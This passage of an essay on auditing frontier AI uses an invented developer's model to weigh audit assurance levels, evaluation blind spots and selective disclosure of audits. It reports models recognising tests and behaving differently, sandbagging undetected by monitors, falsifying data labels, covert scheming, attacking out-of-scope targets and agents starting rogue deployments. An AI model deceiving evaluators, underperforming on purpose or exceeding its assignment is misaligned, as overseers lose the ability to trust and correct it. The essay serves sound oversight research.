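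A system built from safe components can be unsafe. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help with it when an agent splits the work into many innocent-looking steps. Conversely, strong controls around a model with worrying abilities may keep the system's risk low.

Finally, a company may secure one boundary and leave another open. Larkfield could have excellent monitoring on its public interface but keep the trained model's files on a poorly protected server, where a thief could copy them. Thieves have already taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier AI companies.

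Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at computing hardware and governance as well as models. Records of computing use might reveal a training run that nobody mentioned, and interviews might show that staff skip the release checklist when a deadline is close.

However, broad audits have drawbacks. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that moving from a model to a system to several interacting agents means "introducing a lot more sources of variance". An auditor who covers the whole company on the same budget will also have less time for each claim. A reviewer who only needs to know whether Lark can break into networks may learn more from a narrow audit.

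### The four levels

| Level | Duration | Access | Who may audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Inputs and outputs of several model versions, with safety filters on or off; written statements from the company | One evaluation organisation or a small team, which discloses conflicts of interest |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Some model internals; samples of training and testing logs; safety cases; interviews across several departments | One or more accredited organisations, with specialist subcontractors |
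| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Every model in full; training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Several accredited auditors, paid by someone other than the company |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; inspections at short notice | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement |

At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous capabilities, do some red-teaming, read what the company gives them and interview key staff about who reports to whom. They can find capabilities that show up under standard tests, basic failures in safeguards, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. They are likely to miss capabilities that only sophisticated elicitation would reveal, and they can't tell whether staff do what the documents describe. They would also miss undisclosed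 systems and deliberate concealment, because they largely take the company at its word. In Brundage and colleagues' example, the auditor found no evidence in three weeks that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Accountants use the same kind of wording when they give limited assurance, and some other fields would not call this level of work an audit. How much weight the finding deserves depends on how hard the auditor looked.

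AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's evaluations, do much more red-teaming, use model internals to look for sandbagging, and check that the model they examined is the one customers get. They also read release checklists and records of decisions, and ask staff how those decisions were actually made. This can expose negligence, basic security failures and cherry-picked results. If Larkfield had submitted only the short exercises on which Lark does badly, an AAL-2 auditor might find the longer informal runs in the testing logs. But auditors see only samples, so they could miss problems outside those samples, as well as a secret training run or sophisticated fraud. An AAL-2 auditor could conclude, for example, that it reproduced the company's capability evaluations and confirmed that the company had followed its release procedure.

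At AAL-3, auditors can examine everything the company does. They review major training runs and releases as they happen, while automated monitoring looks for changes in the models and for undisclosed training. A certificate stops being valid when something important changes. An oversight body receives the full reports and can inspect the audit itself. The auditors should detect most concealment and any major hidden training run, and could state that the company's computing records rule out an undisclosed run above an agreed size. They could still miss tampering with the monitoring system, collusion between several parties or compromised hardware. Brundage and colleagues think that someone who expected the company to cheat at every opportunity would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high.

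AAL-4 is for that kind of distrust. It borrows from arms control and could be used, for example, to check an agreement between the United States and China. Auditors would use hardware that can prove what it has been running, dismantle samples of chips to look for tampering, make unannounced inspections and offer bounties to whistleblowers. They should detect even fairly small hidden training runs. One possible conclusion is that the company obeyed agreed limits on training models for dangerous capabilities, even allowing for attempts at evasion. The remaining risks are a completely new evasion technique or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

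Brundage and colleagues recommend that all frontier AI undergo at least an AAL-1 audit, and that the leading developers soon move up to AAL-2.

### Costs and forecasts

An AAL-1 audit could cost an estimated $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and an audit at either of the top two levels several million dollars a year. These estimates are very uncertain. Automation might lower the costs, but auditors might spend the savings on more computing power as the risks grow.

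One later investigation suggests that computing could be a large part of an audit's cost. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR used $400,000 of tokens (the units of text by which AI companies charge for model use) to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paid for the tokens. An incident investigation isn't an AAL-1 audit, so the figure doesn't refute the estimate. But spending that much on tokens would use up most or all of an AAL-1 budget, leaving little or nothing to pay the auditors.

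In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 already achievable and counted METR's review of an Anthropic sabotage risk report among the first examples. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by early to mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in protecting intellectual property and standardising methods. Nobody appears to have publicly claimed a level for any later audit. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that his institute plans pilot audits but doesn't mainly aim to be an auditor.

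Several engagements in 2026 had some features of AAL-2. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" but could not make it highly robust. As AAL-2 requires, the assessment covered companies rather than a single product. However, it concentrated on one kind of risk over a four-week window, and any participant could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it.

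Other engagements went deeper but were shorter and narrower. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In the Hugging Face inquiry, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, worked inside OpenAI for six days. They could not query the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly, and the incident was so large that they had to delegate much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents.

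None of these engagements combined the months of work, the breadth and the direct checking that AAL-2 calls for. The forecast could still have been right, because it was about what would be feasible, and companies could have declined an audit that auditors were able to do. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. An arrangement like this could reach AAL-2 or go beyond it, but it began after the forecast period. The forecasts for the higher levels were possibly early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, both only if large investments started soon.

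### Two reports on one company

In the invented case, two auditors have reported on Larkfield. Tarn spent three weeks on an AAL-1 audit of Lark. Holt spent five months on an AAL-2 audit of Lark and Larkfield's practices, and used most of its red-teaming budget on biological risks. For hacking, Holt mainly reran Larkfield's own tests.

| Question | Tarn, AAL-1 | Holt, AAL-2 | Can the reviewer compare them? |
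|---|---|---|---|
| Can Lark take a non-expert through an intrusion? | Specialists tried to bring this out and failed | Lark passed Larkfield's automated suite again | Yes, using the error rates of the two methods |
| How often do the filters fail? | No failures in 500 attacks from Tarn's private collection; people read every answer | No failures in Larkfield's 300 stored attacks; the automated judge catches 60% of failures | Only if both collections represent the same kinds of attempt |
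| Is the tested version the release version? | Larkfield said so | Holt matched the digital fingerprints | Yes, and Holt's evidence is stronger |
| Can anyone use Lark without filters? | Not examined | Forty contractors can, without needing to | No, because only Holt looked |

Holt's higher-level audit gives better evidence on the version question, because Holt checked something that Tarn took on trust. But Tarn's evidence on the capability claim is stronger, because expert red-teaming misses half as many unsafe models as the automated suite. Holt's rerun makes it very unlikely that Larkfield misreported its score. It adds little confidence that Lark lacks the capability, because if the suite missed the capability once, it would probably miss it again.

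With people catching every failure, Tarn's 500 clean trials put the filters' failure rate below about 0.6% at 95% confidence, and Holt's result puts it below 1.7%. Each figure applies only to attacks like those in its own collection, so the two are hard to compare. If Tarn's attacks were older and easier to block, its lower figure would not be evidence that the filters are better than Holt found.

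Tarn never asked about the contractors, so the auditors do not disagree about them either. A headline that contrasted one clean audit with one critical audit would wrongly suggest that they do.

The reviewer can combine the reports, using Tarn's evidence for the capability claim and Holt's for the version, but only if the version Tarn tested has the fingerprint Holt matched. Even then, neither capability result reaches the 99.3% that Lark's case requires.

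Auditors should therefore assign an assurance level to each conclusion as well as to the whole audit. Accountants do something similar with sustainability reports, where a company may obtain reasonable assurance on its direct emissions and limited assurance on everything else.

### Equal levels, unequal audits

AALs differ mostly in inputs, such as time, access, independence or the range of things the auditor examines. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the obvious objection in its title. Brundage and colleagues list what each level can and cannot detect, but these are judgements about a typical audit, and no one has measured how often audits at a given level find a given problem.

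Auditors with more access to a model don't reliably discover more. In the AuditBench experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, an automated auditor that could alter a model's internal activations identified fewer hidden behaviours than one that could only chat with the model. Human auditors may use such tools better, but a form that recorded only the level of access would have made the weaker of these two automated audits look stronger.

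Auditors with the same access can also do different jobs. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, separates confirming a developer's work from testing the model by independent methods. Confirmation can mean rerunning a test or reviewing its design. A rerun can reveal coding errors and sensitivity to small changes in a prompt. A design review can reveal that the test measures general biology knowledge instead of the ability to make a weapon, but it can't catch errors that appear only when someone runs the test. Two AAL-2 auditors who divided their time differently between these tasks would tend to find different problems. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that assessors' results are hard to compare because the field lacks technical standards.

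Comparisons between audits also depend on what auditors publish. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it could not solidly defend the claim and the claim had little bearing on its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies. Both decisions are understandable in a voluntary pilot, and METR deserves credit for disclosing them, but readers could not use the published report to rank the companies, even though all four took part in the same exercise. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that employee-like access may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

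The inputs still matter, because an auditor who takes the company's word for which models exist will not discover a hidden one, however skilled. An AAL is most useful as an upper limit on what an audit could have found. The level alone is enough for a reviewer to reject an AAL-1 report as evidence that Larkfield has no undisclosed systems. To judge a claim that the level does allow, the reviewer still needs to know which methods the auditor used, how much effort went into each and how often each detects known problems.

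Researchers could measure some of this by planting problems in an audit, as they do in models. With the company's agreement, they could insert a false entry into a copy of its computing records, or leave an unauthorised account on a test server, and see which audit teams notice. This would show whether two AAL-2 teams are roughly as good at finding the same discrepancy, but not how a team would cope with a company determined to deceive it.

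### What happened with the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria, an international standard for computer security evaluation dating from the 1990s, has seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, from EAL1 ("functionally tested") to EAL7 ("formally verified design and tested"). A vendor writes a security target, which states what its product protects and which threats it resists. A licensed laboratory checks the product against that document, and a national body certifies the result. Higher levels require more detailed design documents, more testing and a more demanding search for vulnerabilities.

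A product can earn a high assurance level against undemanding requirements. In 2002, Microsoft's Windows 2000 earned an EAL4 certificate against requirements that assumed well-managed, non-hostile users and only casual or accidental attempts to break in. The certificate was accurate, but it was little use to a buyer worried about determined attackers on the internet. Two EAL4 certificates are comparable only if the products were evaluated against comparable requirements, just as two AAL-2 conclusions are comparable only if they concern the same claim.

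The Common Criteria grades how strong an attacker the product must withstand, which the AALs leave vague. Laboratories rate an attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs, and the required resistance rises from basic at the lower levels to high at EAL6 and EAL7. An AI auditor could report red-teaming in the same way. A reviewer would learn much more from "four specialists failed after three weeks with permission to retrain the model" than from "AAL-1".

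Evidence on whether laboratories applied the levels consistently is mostly indirect. Governments in the scheme used to recognise each other's certificates up to EAL4. In 2014 they lowered the limit to EAL2 for most products, partly to make results more comparable and repeatable. They kept recognition above EAL2 for products evaluated against detailed requirements that governments, vendors and laboratories had written together. The United States had already begun to replace the levels with shared requirements and specified tests for each type of product. These changes are some evidence that a level didn't ensure equal work, but governments also wanted evaluations to be cheaper and faster. The changes don't show how often laboratories would have disagreed about the same product. Measuring that would require sending one product with known flaws to several laboratories.

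European governments continued to recognise much higher levels for smart cards, where a small group of laboratories shares attack methods and agrees on how to rate them. This probably makes their results more consistent, but it can't protect against a flaw that none of them thinks to look for. In 2017, researchers discovered that software in widely used Infineon chips produced weak encryption keys. The affected products included Estonian identity cards and chips certified at EAL5 or above.

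## Where confidence cannot be made equal

Evaluators of AI models miss some failures by accident, as when one specialist happens not to try the right tool but another probably would. They miss others because their method has a blind spot, a kind of failure it doesn't detect however often they repeat it. Extra work can justify equal confidence in two methods that differ only in accidental misses, but it can't remove a blind spot that only one of them has.

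### The ceiling on confidence

In the invented case, suppose Larkfield hires red-teamers for short campaigns, each with a 30% chance of missing an intrusion capability by accident. Every campaign uses new specialists, so these misses are independent. Suppose also that 5% of unsafe models always hide the capability from red-teamers. After k campaigns, the false-pass rate is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3ᵏ

which can never fall below 5%. The table shows the reviewer's confidence in Lark after a run of passes, starting from 80% and assuming that every safe model passes.

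| Campaigns passed | No blind spot | 5% of unsafe models always hide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.0% | 92.3% |
| 2 | 97.8% | 96.7% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 98.1% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 98.7% |
| Unlimited | Approaches 100% | Never above 98.8% |

Because of the blind spot, even a hundred campaigns would fall short of the 99.3% target for each part of Lark's case, though three would be enough without it.

If P is the starting confidence and h is the chance that an unsafe model always hides the capability, the ceiling is

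P / (P + (1 − P) × h)

For Lark this is 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.01), or about 98.8%. To reach 99.3%, h would have to be about 2.8% or less. A reviewer who started at 50% would have a ceiling of 95.2% and would need h to be about 0.7% or less.

Nobody can determine h from the test results, because the method passes models that always hide their capabilities. Evaluators can plant hidden capabilities and count how many the method never finds, but they can only hide them in ways they already know about. The reviewer's value for h is therefore partly a judgement, and the reviewer should write it down before testing so that Larkfield can dispute it.

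### When two methods share a blind spot

Requiring both expert red-teaming (method A, which passes 5% of unsafe models) and the automated suite (method B, which passes 10%) is the obvious remedy, but it may add no confidence beyond what A gives alone, because both methods may miss the same models. If they miss models independently, only 0.5% of unsafe models pass both, and confidence in Lark rises to about 99.9%. If B misses every model that A misses, 5% of unsafe models still pass both, and confidence stays near 98.6%. A reviewer who knew only the two error rates couldn't tell which case applied.

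To reach 99.3%, B has to catch about half of the unsafe models that A misses. This is hard to check because A misses so few. In a test on 100 unsafe models, A would miss about five. If B caught all five, the 95% lower bound on its detection rate for such models would be 55%, which is just enough. If B caught only four, the bound would be 34%, which is too low.

A reviewer could easily overestimate how independent one of OpenAI's methods is from a fixed test suite, because the two look very different. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes the method, in which researchers take de-identified conversations from a recent model's real use, keep the opening fixed and let the new model write the next response. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that this method and fixed test suites share a weakness. When the task involves tools, another model has to simulate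 what the tools return, and inconsistencies can reveal that the environment is artificial.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests how realistic the simulation is by asking a judge model to pick the real record from a pair, one real and one simulated, for the same task. The judge picked the simulated record 42.6% of the time, where a perfect simulation would score 50%. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, although that traffic came from several models. Astra still had about 57% fewer flags for seriously misaligned behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI compared them only on tasks where neither had voiced suspicion. That check is useful, but it can't remove cases where a model noticed the test and didn't mention it.

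### Models that recognise tests

If a model can tell that it is in a test, several different methods may miss the same problem. To measure this ability, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models up to five questions about each of 746 transcripts to find out whether the models took it for a test. Of these transcripts, 413 came from evaluations and the rest from real use. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three closed-source families did best. Using the same questions for every model understated the ability by up to 0.08, so an evaluator who concludes that a model can't recognise a test may have asked the wrong questions.

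Models can recognise a test when asked, but they also think about being tested unprompted. Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Astra for three days, and OpenAI included the results in its system card. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being in an evaluation in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol had (17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100). Apollo concluded that, because awareness was so frequent and the testing period so short, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo had earlier been unable to finish its assessment of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 for a similar reason. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as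 finding more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor.

Counting only the evaluation awareness that a model expresses in its reasoning probably understates how often it occurs. Anthropic reported significant rates of awareness in Mythos 5 that were "not always verbalized". For Mythos 5.2, it used tools that examine model internals, which linked signs of awareness to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which reports these figures, objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

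Knowing it is being tested doesn't always make a model look safer. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI, who compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' beliefs about what the test measured seemed to matter most. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed it was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match the test and real cases only approximately, and that six models is a small sample.

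Other results point in the opposite direction. *SayDo* (2026) tests the safety of models that control robots in simulation. All three open-weight models it examined had a lower rate of unsafe episodes when they suspected a test. For one of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the rate was 24% when it suspected a test and 39% when it did not. In one episode, however, a model reasoned that it was probably meant to complete a hazardous task for the evaluation, and completed it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment that put Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included a statement that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single environment, and peralice calls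 the work very tentative. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak connection between detecting a test and behaving differently in open models, though it studied the change in behaviour closely in just one.

A reviewer therefore can't apply a standard correction to every score, because the correction could be upward or downward and could change with the next model. This also limits comparisons between methods. If Lark recognised the automated suite but not a human trial, the difference between the results would depend partly on what Lark inferred about the suite, so the result of an equivalence test on last year's models might not hold for Lark.

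### Deliberate underperformance and access to internals

For an inability argument, the most worrying response to a test is sandbagging. Kumari reports that Anthropic gives two broad reasons a model might sandbag. It could be reluctant to behave dishonestly, or it could have a misaligned reason, such as improving its chances of release or reducing the monitoring it faces.

OpenAI found that when researchers told Astra to underperform, it could do so without being detected, even by monitors built to catch sandbagging. OpenAI doesn't claim that Astra does this unprompted, but it says that deliberate failure would be difficult to tell from inability by looking only at a model's actions. Running more tasks of the same kind wouldn't help, because a model that can't break into a network and one that holds back could leave the same record of failures.

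In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read a model's reasoning usually did much better than monitors that saw only its actions. However, Astra's reasoning revealed less than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and OpenAI concluded that auditors also need other methods.

Some of those methods need access to model internals. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers altered internal signals related to test awareness and saw safety-relevant behaviour change. Auditors can use this method to estimate how much awareness affects a result, but not if they can only send prompts and read answers.

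A company can remove some of these limits by contract. Apollo had to compare Astra's awareness with that of the older GPT-5.5 because it couldn't see GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Goodfire, which will analyse model internals, and Apollo, which will have six people at OpenAI for four months. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the agreements still fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised. Better contracts also won't remove the scientific limit. Nobody has shown how to establish from a model's internals that it lacks a capability like the one in Larkfield's claim.

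### Rare harms and future use

OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks and graded misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system, and level 4 covers behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. Astra had 34 flags at level 3 and none at level 4.

If the tasks were independent and the monitor caught every case, the 95% upper bound on the rate of level 4 behaviour would be about 1 in 18,000, which still allows about 55 cases in a million tasks. The monitor's detection rate is also unknown, because it has only raised a level 4 flag by mistake or in synthetic tests.

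More simulated tasks would lower the bound, but the most serious failures may happen only under conditions that never occur in ordinary work. UK AISI tested whether Astra would attack targets outside its assignment in a simulated hacking exercise. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. These rates apply only to the instructions and situations in the test, and UK AISI notes that it tested a small range of behaviours.

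Rare harms and test awareness can also occur together. OpenAI, working with Apollo, trained two models to reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the rate of covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% in one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other. But rare, serious failures remained, and OpenAI acknowledged that the models' greater awareness of being tested might have affected the results.

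OpenAI now also uses AI auditors that keep changing the task to provoke a failure. OpenAI says these auditors have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records to replace lost data. They are better suited to finding rare failures than a random sample. But because they look for situations in which the model fails, their results show what can happen and don't measure how often it does.

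Predictions about future use have a similar limit. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* argues that when a representative set of conversations is replayed, coverage depends largely on sample size. That works only while future conversations resemble recent ones, and people will try new things with a more capable model. Larkfield could replay last month's conversations to predict how customers will use Lark next month, but if it plans to let them run Lark unattended for days, it has no records of such use to replay. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure results mean much outside the settings evaluators tested.

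### Why different arguments lack a common scale

Suppose Larkfield could defend Lark against the risk of network intrusions with any of three arguments, each with its own number:

- Inability: after a pass from expert red-teaming, there is a 1.4% chance that Lark has the capability.
- Control: the filters fail in 1% of serious attempts.
- Trustworthiness: Lark agreed to help in 3 of 2,000 test conversations, or 0.15%.

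Having the lowest number doesn't make the trustworthiness argument the strongest, because the three numbers measure different things. The 1.4% is a degree of belief about one fact, the 1% is a frequency across attackers, and the 0.15% is a frequency across conversations that Larkfield wrote.

To compare inability with control, the reviewer could convert both into expected intrusions. Suppose there will be 1,000 serious attempts a year. Under the control argument, if every filter failure leads to an intrusion, there will be about ten intrusions a year. Under the inability argument, there will most likely be none, but there is a 1.4% chance that Lark can help people who ask. If all 1,000 attempts would then succeed, the expected number is 14, and control is the stronger argument. If only half would succeed, the expected number is 7, and inability is stronger. Nobody has measured what share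 would succeed, because testers have never seen the capability in Lark. A reviewer might also worry more about a small chance of 1,000 intrusions than about ten intrusions every year.

The trustworthiness figure needs a further conversion, from how Lark behaves in tests to how it behaves in real use. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, the gap between the two varied between models by as much as 27 percentage points. A developer could assume values for all these unknowns and put the three arguments on one scale, but the ranking would depend more on the assumptions than on the evidence.

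### Ranking methods without a common scale

A reviewer can still produce a partial ranking, which orders some pairs of methods and leaves the rest unranked. The easiest case is two methods that test the same claim, where the first passes no more unsafe models than the second and at least as many safe ones. A pass from the first then justifies at least as much confidence as a pass from the second, whatever the reviewer believed beforehand. For example, three weeks of red-teaming is at least as good as the first week of the same campaign, if people check every reported success so that the extra time doesn't create false alarms.

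Methods A and B don't meet this condition, because A misses fewer unsafe models but also fails more safe ones. The reviewer can still rank them, even with only rough error rates, by dividing the share of safe models each method passes by the share of unsafe models it passes. Suppose A passes 90% of safe models and 3% to 8% of unsafe ones, while B passes 99% of safe models and 9% to 14% of unsafe ones. A's lowest possible ratio is 0.90/0.08, or 11.3, and B's highest is 0.99/0.09, or 11.0, so a pass from A is stronger evidence of safety anywhere in those ranges. If A could pass as many as 9% of unsafe models, its lowest ratio would be 10, and the reviewer should leave the two methods unranked.

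A test can also rank models correctly when their absolute scores are wrong. OpenAI says that models with better scores on the test of respecting warnings tended to do better in real use, even though the test underestimated them all. On this evidence, which comes from only six models, a developer might use such a test to choose between two versions of a model, but not to show that either version respects warnings 99% of the time.

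The reviewer should usually leave two methods unranked when each catches failures that the other misses, as with a human trial and an automated suite. Ranking one above the other means deciding which failures matter more, and the reviewer should make that decision openly.

### What a reviewer can do

Suppose the reviewer sets h at 5%, so that no amount of red-teaming can raise confidence in the capability claim to 99.3%. Larkfield could then narrow the claim. It might release Lark only to 50 vetted security firms, remove the tools for long unattended work, and claim only that this version, when used by those firms, won't guide a non-expert through an intrusion. The release has to be as narrow as the claim. If Larkfield rewrote the claim as "specialists failed to achieve an intrusion in three weeks" and still released Lark to everyone, the new claim would be almost certain but would no longer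 show that the release was safe.

The reviewer could also cap confidence in the capability claim at 98.8%, whatever the test results, which leaves at least 1.2% doubt. Adding 0.7% for each of the other six parts brings the total to 5.4%, just over the 5% allowed. Allowing only 0.1% for the claim that the tested version is the released one, which is easy to check, would reduce the total to 4.8%. That would leave little room for further doubt about whether a 1% failure rate is low enough.

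Requiring a different kind of evidence can raise the limit on confidence if the new evidence doesn't share the blind spot. A second red team would probably share it, but an examination of Lark's internals might not. A control argument that holds even if Lark has the capability might also avoid it. Kumari reports that Anthropic similarly intends to keep parallel lines of argument while it works on making its tests more realistic.

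Shortening the approval from a year to three months would cut the number of attempts by about three-quarters if they arrive at a steady rate. It would also let the reviewer use newer evidence, which matters because, as OpenAI says, evidence that established confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. But a shorter approval doesn't make Lark any more likely to lack the capability, and it can't undo the theft of a copy.

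Finally, the reviewer can refuse the substitution. This makes sense when the substitute would miss severe failures that the reference method can detect. For example, a reviewer worried about capabilities that appear only under adaptive testing should reject the automated suite. Refusal only keeps the existing standard, and expert red-teaming alone still falls short of the target.

### Whether high-confidence cases are possible for the most capable systems

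Some AI safety researchers doubt that developers will be able to write high-confidence safety cases for systems that outperform top human experts at most intellectual work, at least if such systems arrive within a few years. Developers could no longer use an inability argument. A control argument would have to hold against a system that might be better than its overseers at finding gaps in the controls, and developers would also have to stop well-resourced governments from stealing the system. A trustworthiness argument would have to rule out the possibility that the system behaves well only when observed, even though most of the evidence would come from observing it.

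Reviewers who start far apart would still be far apart after seeing evidence like this. If the evidence were five times as likely to appear if the system were trustworthy than if it were not, a reviewer who began with 20% doubt would end with 4.8%, while one who began with 2% would end with 0.4%. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, quoted by NPR, wrote that people are losing the ability to evaluate models in contexts where the models believe nobody is watching.

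Barrett and colleagues, who share some of these doubts, suggest that several different arguments for the same claim could do better than a single argument whose parts must all hold. The claim would still have support if one argument failed. This is a good reply if the arguments fail for different reasons, but a weaker one if test awareness could undermine several of them at once.

Others reply that evidence can be valuable without supporting a high-confidence case. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group for evaluators, told NPR that evaluation results are among the best evidence the industry has. Mallen has doubts about results outside tested settings, but he sees fairly strong evidence that current systems don't game their tasks for very long-term goals. This finding is useful for today's models, but it doesn't resolve the sceptics' concern about much more capable ones.

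Better methods might also arrive in time. OpenAI says that, past a certain limit, it will not accept further loss of its ability to monitor its models unless it has new ways to demonstrate alignment. It hasn't said what the limit is, so the commitment is hard for outsiders to check.

The sceptics are more persuasive about trustworthiness than about narrow claims like Larkfield's, where testers can at least build models that have the capability and measure how often they detect it. Some sceptics conclude that developers should estimate the risk honestly instead of aiming for a threshold they can't meet, since competitive pressure will lead them to proceed anyway. An honest estimate would be better than a safety case that claims 99% confidence without support. But a failed safety case is also useful to a reviewer who can block a release, because it shows which part of the argument the developer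 couldn't support.

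## How choosing among methods and auditors weakens a favourable result

The confidence figures so far assume that Larkfield picked its auditor without regard to the verdict it was likely to get, and that the reviewer sees every verdict. If either assumption is wrong, a pass is weaker evidence than the auditor's error rates suggest. A developer can arrange a favourable audit in three ways, alone or in combination:

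- It hires an auditor that it knows to be lenient.
- It commissions several audits and discloses only the best result.
- It stays with one auditor, which softens its findings because it hopes for future work or continued access to the developer's models.

### Disclosing the best of several audits

In the invented case, suppose that several firms offer expert red-teaming, each with the error rates of method A. They pass 90% of safe models and 5% of unsafe ones, and their errors are independent. Larkfield hires k of them and shows the reviewer one pass. The chance that an unsafe model gets at least one pass is

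1 − 0.95ᵏ

and for a safe model it is 1 − 0.1ᵏ. Putting these into Bayes' rule in place of the rates for a single audit gives the reviewer's doubt, starting from a 20% chance that Lark is unsafe.

| Firms hired | Unsafe model gets at least one pass | Safe model gets at least one pass | Doubt after a disclosed pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 90% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 99% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 99.9% | 3.4% |
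| 5 | 22.6% | Almost always | 5.4% |
| 10 | 40.1% | Almost always | 9.1% |

Hiring five firms makes the doubt almost four times as large. With enough firms, the doubt would return to the original 20%, because any model would eventually get a pass.

The 5.4% is an average over everything the other four firms might have found. If all four had failed Lark, a reviewer who thought the disclosed pass was the only audit would be 98.6% confident that Lark was safe, while a reviewer who saw all five reports would be about 99% sure that it was unsafe.

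Larkfield could also hire the firms one at a time and stop at the first pass. If the first firm passes Lark, the doubt is 1.4%, as before. If the first firm fails Lark and the second passes it, the doubt is about 12%. If the first two fail it and the third passes it, the doubt is 56%. The reviewer could receive an identical report in all three cases.

A developer can do the same with methods, usually at much lower cost. Larkfield's engineers could run five automated suites in an afternoon, submit only the one that Lark passed, and think of the other four as practice.

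### When auditors tend to agree

Real auditors share training, tools and ideas about what to try, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If five firms always gave the same verdict, Larkfield would gain nothing by hiring more than one, and the doubt would stay at 1.4%. If the firms instead all agreed on half of all models and judged the other half independently, an unsafe model would have a 13.8% chance of passing at least one of the five audits, and the doubt would be 3.5%.

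Shared errors are a disadvantage when the reviewer requires several methods to pass Lark. But when the developer discloses only the best result, shared errors limit the harm from this selective disclosure, because the developer has fewer different verdicts to choose from.

Some firms may also usually be more lenient than others. Suppose one of five firms passes 21% of unsafe models and the other four pass 1% each, so the average is still 5%. If Larkfield knows which firm is lenient, it can hire that firm alone, and the doubt after a pass is 5.5%. Larkfield gets about the same advantage as it would from five audits but pays for only one. It also has no unfavourable reports to hide, so a reviewer who demanded to see every report would find nothing missing.

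Knowing the model helps a developer even more than knowing the auditors. Engineers who know that their model, Lark, does badly on short exercises can choose a firm that uses only short exercises, even if that firm's error rate across all models is low.

For the third route, suppose a firm at first passes 5% of unsafe models, but passes 20% once it depends on Larkfield for next year's contract. The doubt is then 5.3%. Nobody has measured such rates for AI auditors, so the evidence on how much developers could gain comes mostly from other fields.

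### The pollution audits in Gujarat

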